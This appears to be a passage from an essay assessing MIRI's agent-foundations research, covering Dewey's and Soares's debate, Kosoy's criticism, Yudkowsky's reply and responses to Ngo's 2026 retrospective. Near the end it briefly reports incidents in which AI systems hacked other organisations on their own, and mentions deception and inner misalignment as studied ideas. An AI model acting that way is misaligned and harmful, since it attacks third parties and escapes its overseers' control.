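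The choice of papers may have made the reviewers' verdict harsher, but it probably doesn't fully explain it. Dewey reported that the reviewers generally described the papers' questions accurately, as well as how they were meant to relate to AI risk. Some found the work novel and impressive, especially Fallenstein and Kumar's paper, so they could recognise good work without believing that it would make AI safer.

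Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) announces an October 2017 grant of $3.75 million over three years, up from $500,000 in 2016. Between the two grants, Open Philanthropy had received a favourable review of logical induction. Its reasons for keeping the first grant small included doubts about MIRI's approach, difficulty judging the technical quality of the work, and concern that a large grant would look like a stronger endorsement than it intended. A good review of one theorem can do more to settle doubts about the quality of the research than doubts about whether builders will use it.

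### Dewey's doubts and Soares's answer

Dewey led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, and MIRI had listed his evaluation among the outside endorsements of its work in its appeal at the end of 2016. In 2017 he published a detailed account of his doubts about highly reliable agent design. He agreed with MIRI that theories such as AIXI and causal decision theory were unsatisfactory, and that some design mistakes could be catastrophic. But he gave only about a 20 per cent chance that a mature version of this research would significantly help people build aligned AI, even if they did little other alignment research. Once he allowed for that other research, he lowered the figure to about 10 per cent.

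Dewey looked for cases in which someone had used a complete set of axioms for reasoning to predict, explain or fix a problem in an AI system, and found none. AIXI and Solomonoff's predictor seemed the closest precedents. Two accomplished machine learning researchers told him that AIXI had inspired them, but he thought this made a much weaker case than MIRI's. He pointed out that one might be able to describe a neural network as an approximation of Solomonoff's predictor without learning anything useful about how the network works or fails.

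Dewey preferred to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve, and to have them consult people when unsure. He relied on Christiano's argument that such a system doesn't need a perfect grasp of human wishes. With even a rough grasp, it should recognise that people don't want it to manipulate them, and it could then ask them about the rest. Christiano thought that a wide range of behaviour would be good enough and would lead towards the right behaviour. Dewey expected that if deeper theory were needed, failures in earlier systems would probably reveal this, though he accepted that some failures would appear only in very capable systems.

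Soares replied that AIXI had little influence partly because it combined ideas the field already used. He thought the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes was a better example of what basic theory could do. As in the rocket story, he expected that understanding how a system reasons would help with many kinds of failure, and he did not tie each problem to a specific accident.

Soares used the programming language C as an example of how a small early choice can cause lasting trouble. Its designers decided in the early 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and this was still a major source of security flaws decades later. Soares didn't expect every serious flaw in an AGI project to cause a catastrophe. He thought it more likely that the system wouldn't work, or that its makers would see that it was misaligned and be unable to fix it in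 a reasonable time.

Events since then have supported Dewey's doubt that the theory would apply. Much of the chance he gave it depended on advanced AI looking very different from the systems of 2017, but the leading systems are still trained networks. Soares's warning about early design choices is harder to test, because the worst consequences might appear only in systems more capable than today's.

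Dewey was still eager for Open Philanthropy to fund some of the research, because few other people were doing it and even a 10 per cent chance that it would help was enough for him. He thought MIRI's size at the time was about right.

Dewey also took it as a bad sign that few AI researchers advocated the work. In a 2026 retrospective, Ngo, who had since taken up agent foundations himself, criticised this argument for relying on the judgement of people who did not yet take the risks of AGI seriously. Dewey had partly anticipated this objection. He believed that MIRI had significantly advanced philosophical decision theory even though few professional philosophers said so, and he blamed social and communication problems for that. He thought such problems were less likely to explain AI researchers' reaction, because he knew his technical advisers well and trusted their understanding.

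### Did MIRI choose the wrong mathematics?

Vanessa Kosoy, whose infra-Bayesian research MIRI had helped to fund, made a different criticism in an online exchange with Yudkowsky. She thought MIRI had relied heavily on logic and causal networks and "mostly ignored learning theory". She said it had then recruited people who accepted its methods, and she suspected this had led to inertia and groupthink. In her view, these early assumptions and the lack of progress that followed had made MIRI too pessimistic about anyone solving the problem.

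Yudkowsky disagreed with this account. He said MIRI had looked "under some street lights where the light was better" because he didn't think other people's blundering around in the dark was helping much. In a vaguer field, researchers could keep going until they found a bad solution that passed their own imprecise standards. He said MIRI's explicit idea at the time was to train people on problems where exact criteria would show even an inexperienced thinker that an answer was wrong.

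Kosoy asked whether he meant that the research had been practice for harder problems, or that MIRI had never had much hope of finding the answer there. If it was practice, she thought it had served its purpose and MIRI could have moved on. If MIRI had never had much hope, she saw no reason for such pessimism. She argued that people had already created game theory, information theory and the theory of computation from imprecise ideas and without much data, and that a theory of rational agents could be developed in the same way. She agreed that searching where it was easiest to look had helped MIRI define several problems, but she did not think the solutions were there.

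Her criticism fits the early tiling work, which was about proof, and FDT, which depends on a causal diagram, better than it fits the results about learning. MIRI may have neglected learning theory as a field, but logical induction describes how a reasoner improves its guesses over time, and the 2016 reflective oracle work includes a theorem about how agents learn to play well.

It is also unclear whether learning theory would have made the results more useful. Infra-Bayesianism relies on it and is still a theory of idealised agents. Kosoy thought it more likely than not that people would have a good theory of deep learning itself within a decade. Such a theory would address what builders lack much more directly than changing the mathematical tools used in agent foundations.

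Yudkowsky's reply explains why MIRI produced theorems better than it explains why those theorems should help. Problems with checkable answers are good for training mathematicians but may lead them away from whatever makes real systems hard to understand. The 2014 agenda also required its problems to bear specifically on alignment, so MIRI did not present the work merely as practice at the time.

### Alignment work in 2025 and 2026

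Researchers are still developing MIRI's results. Demski and colleagues work on tiling, and Meulemans and colleagues at Google extended the work on reflective oracles in 2025. Both groups prove theorems about idealised agents. There seems to be no published case of developers using any of the five results to train, test or correct one of today's leading AI systems.

The responses to Ngo's retrospective support this. Ngo defends agent foundations as the only part of alignment research that consistently aims at deep scientific progress, though he admits that he has an interest in saying so because he works in the field. One reader, who had come up with the main result on programs that cooperate by Löb's theorem, called agent foundations "only" an extremely enjoyable field of mathematics and philosophy, and saw little connection between it and aligning the AI systems that people are now developing.

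Another reader listed the theoretical work they found most promising, including singular learning theory, which studies how networks learn, and research on games with several agents and on using causal graphs to define an agent. Ngo counted the last two as agent foundations, so the field is wider than MIRI's results, but the reader added that none of the listed work was ready for use in AI systems. The reader had also praised the progress of more practical safety research, which Ngo found bizarre after recent incidents in which AI systems hacked other organisations on their own. Those incidents are a reason to doubt current safety methods, but they don't show that agent foundations would have prevented them.

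The case for practical influence is stronger for learned optimisation. One participant argued that ideas such as deception and inner misalignment, which people now study in trained systems, came more from theoretical safety research than from machine learning. This history is plausible, but the ideas don't rest on the mathematics of the five results.

Ngo also thought that lack of money had held MIRI back. By his count, MIRI received less than a tenth of Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety in 2017, while OpenAI received $30 million. More money might have kept more researchers at work, but lack of money is unlikely to be the main explanation, because when MIRI's budget grew, MIRI put much of the new effort into software.

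The discussion also returned to whether intelligence has a compact theory. One reader thought intelligence was probably too complicated for a theory like those in physics, and that studying human intelligence would be more relevant. Ngo replied that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or life before Darwin, although he accepted that some subjects had stayed messy. Someone else pointed out that very few people had seriously looked for such a theory, while enormous effort had gone into improving deep learning.

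Another participant argued that engineering often has to come before theory, since people built steam engines more than a century before they developed thermodynamics. Someone pointed out in reply that James Watt's improved engine depended on Joseph Black's research into heat. But Black could measure how much heat it took to boil water, while MIRI's theorists could not make comparable measurements because they had no agent of the kind they described.
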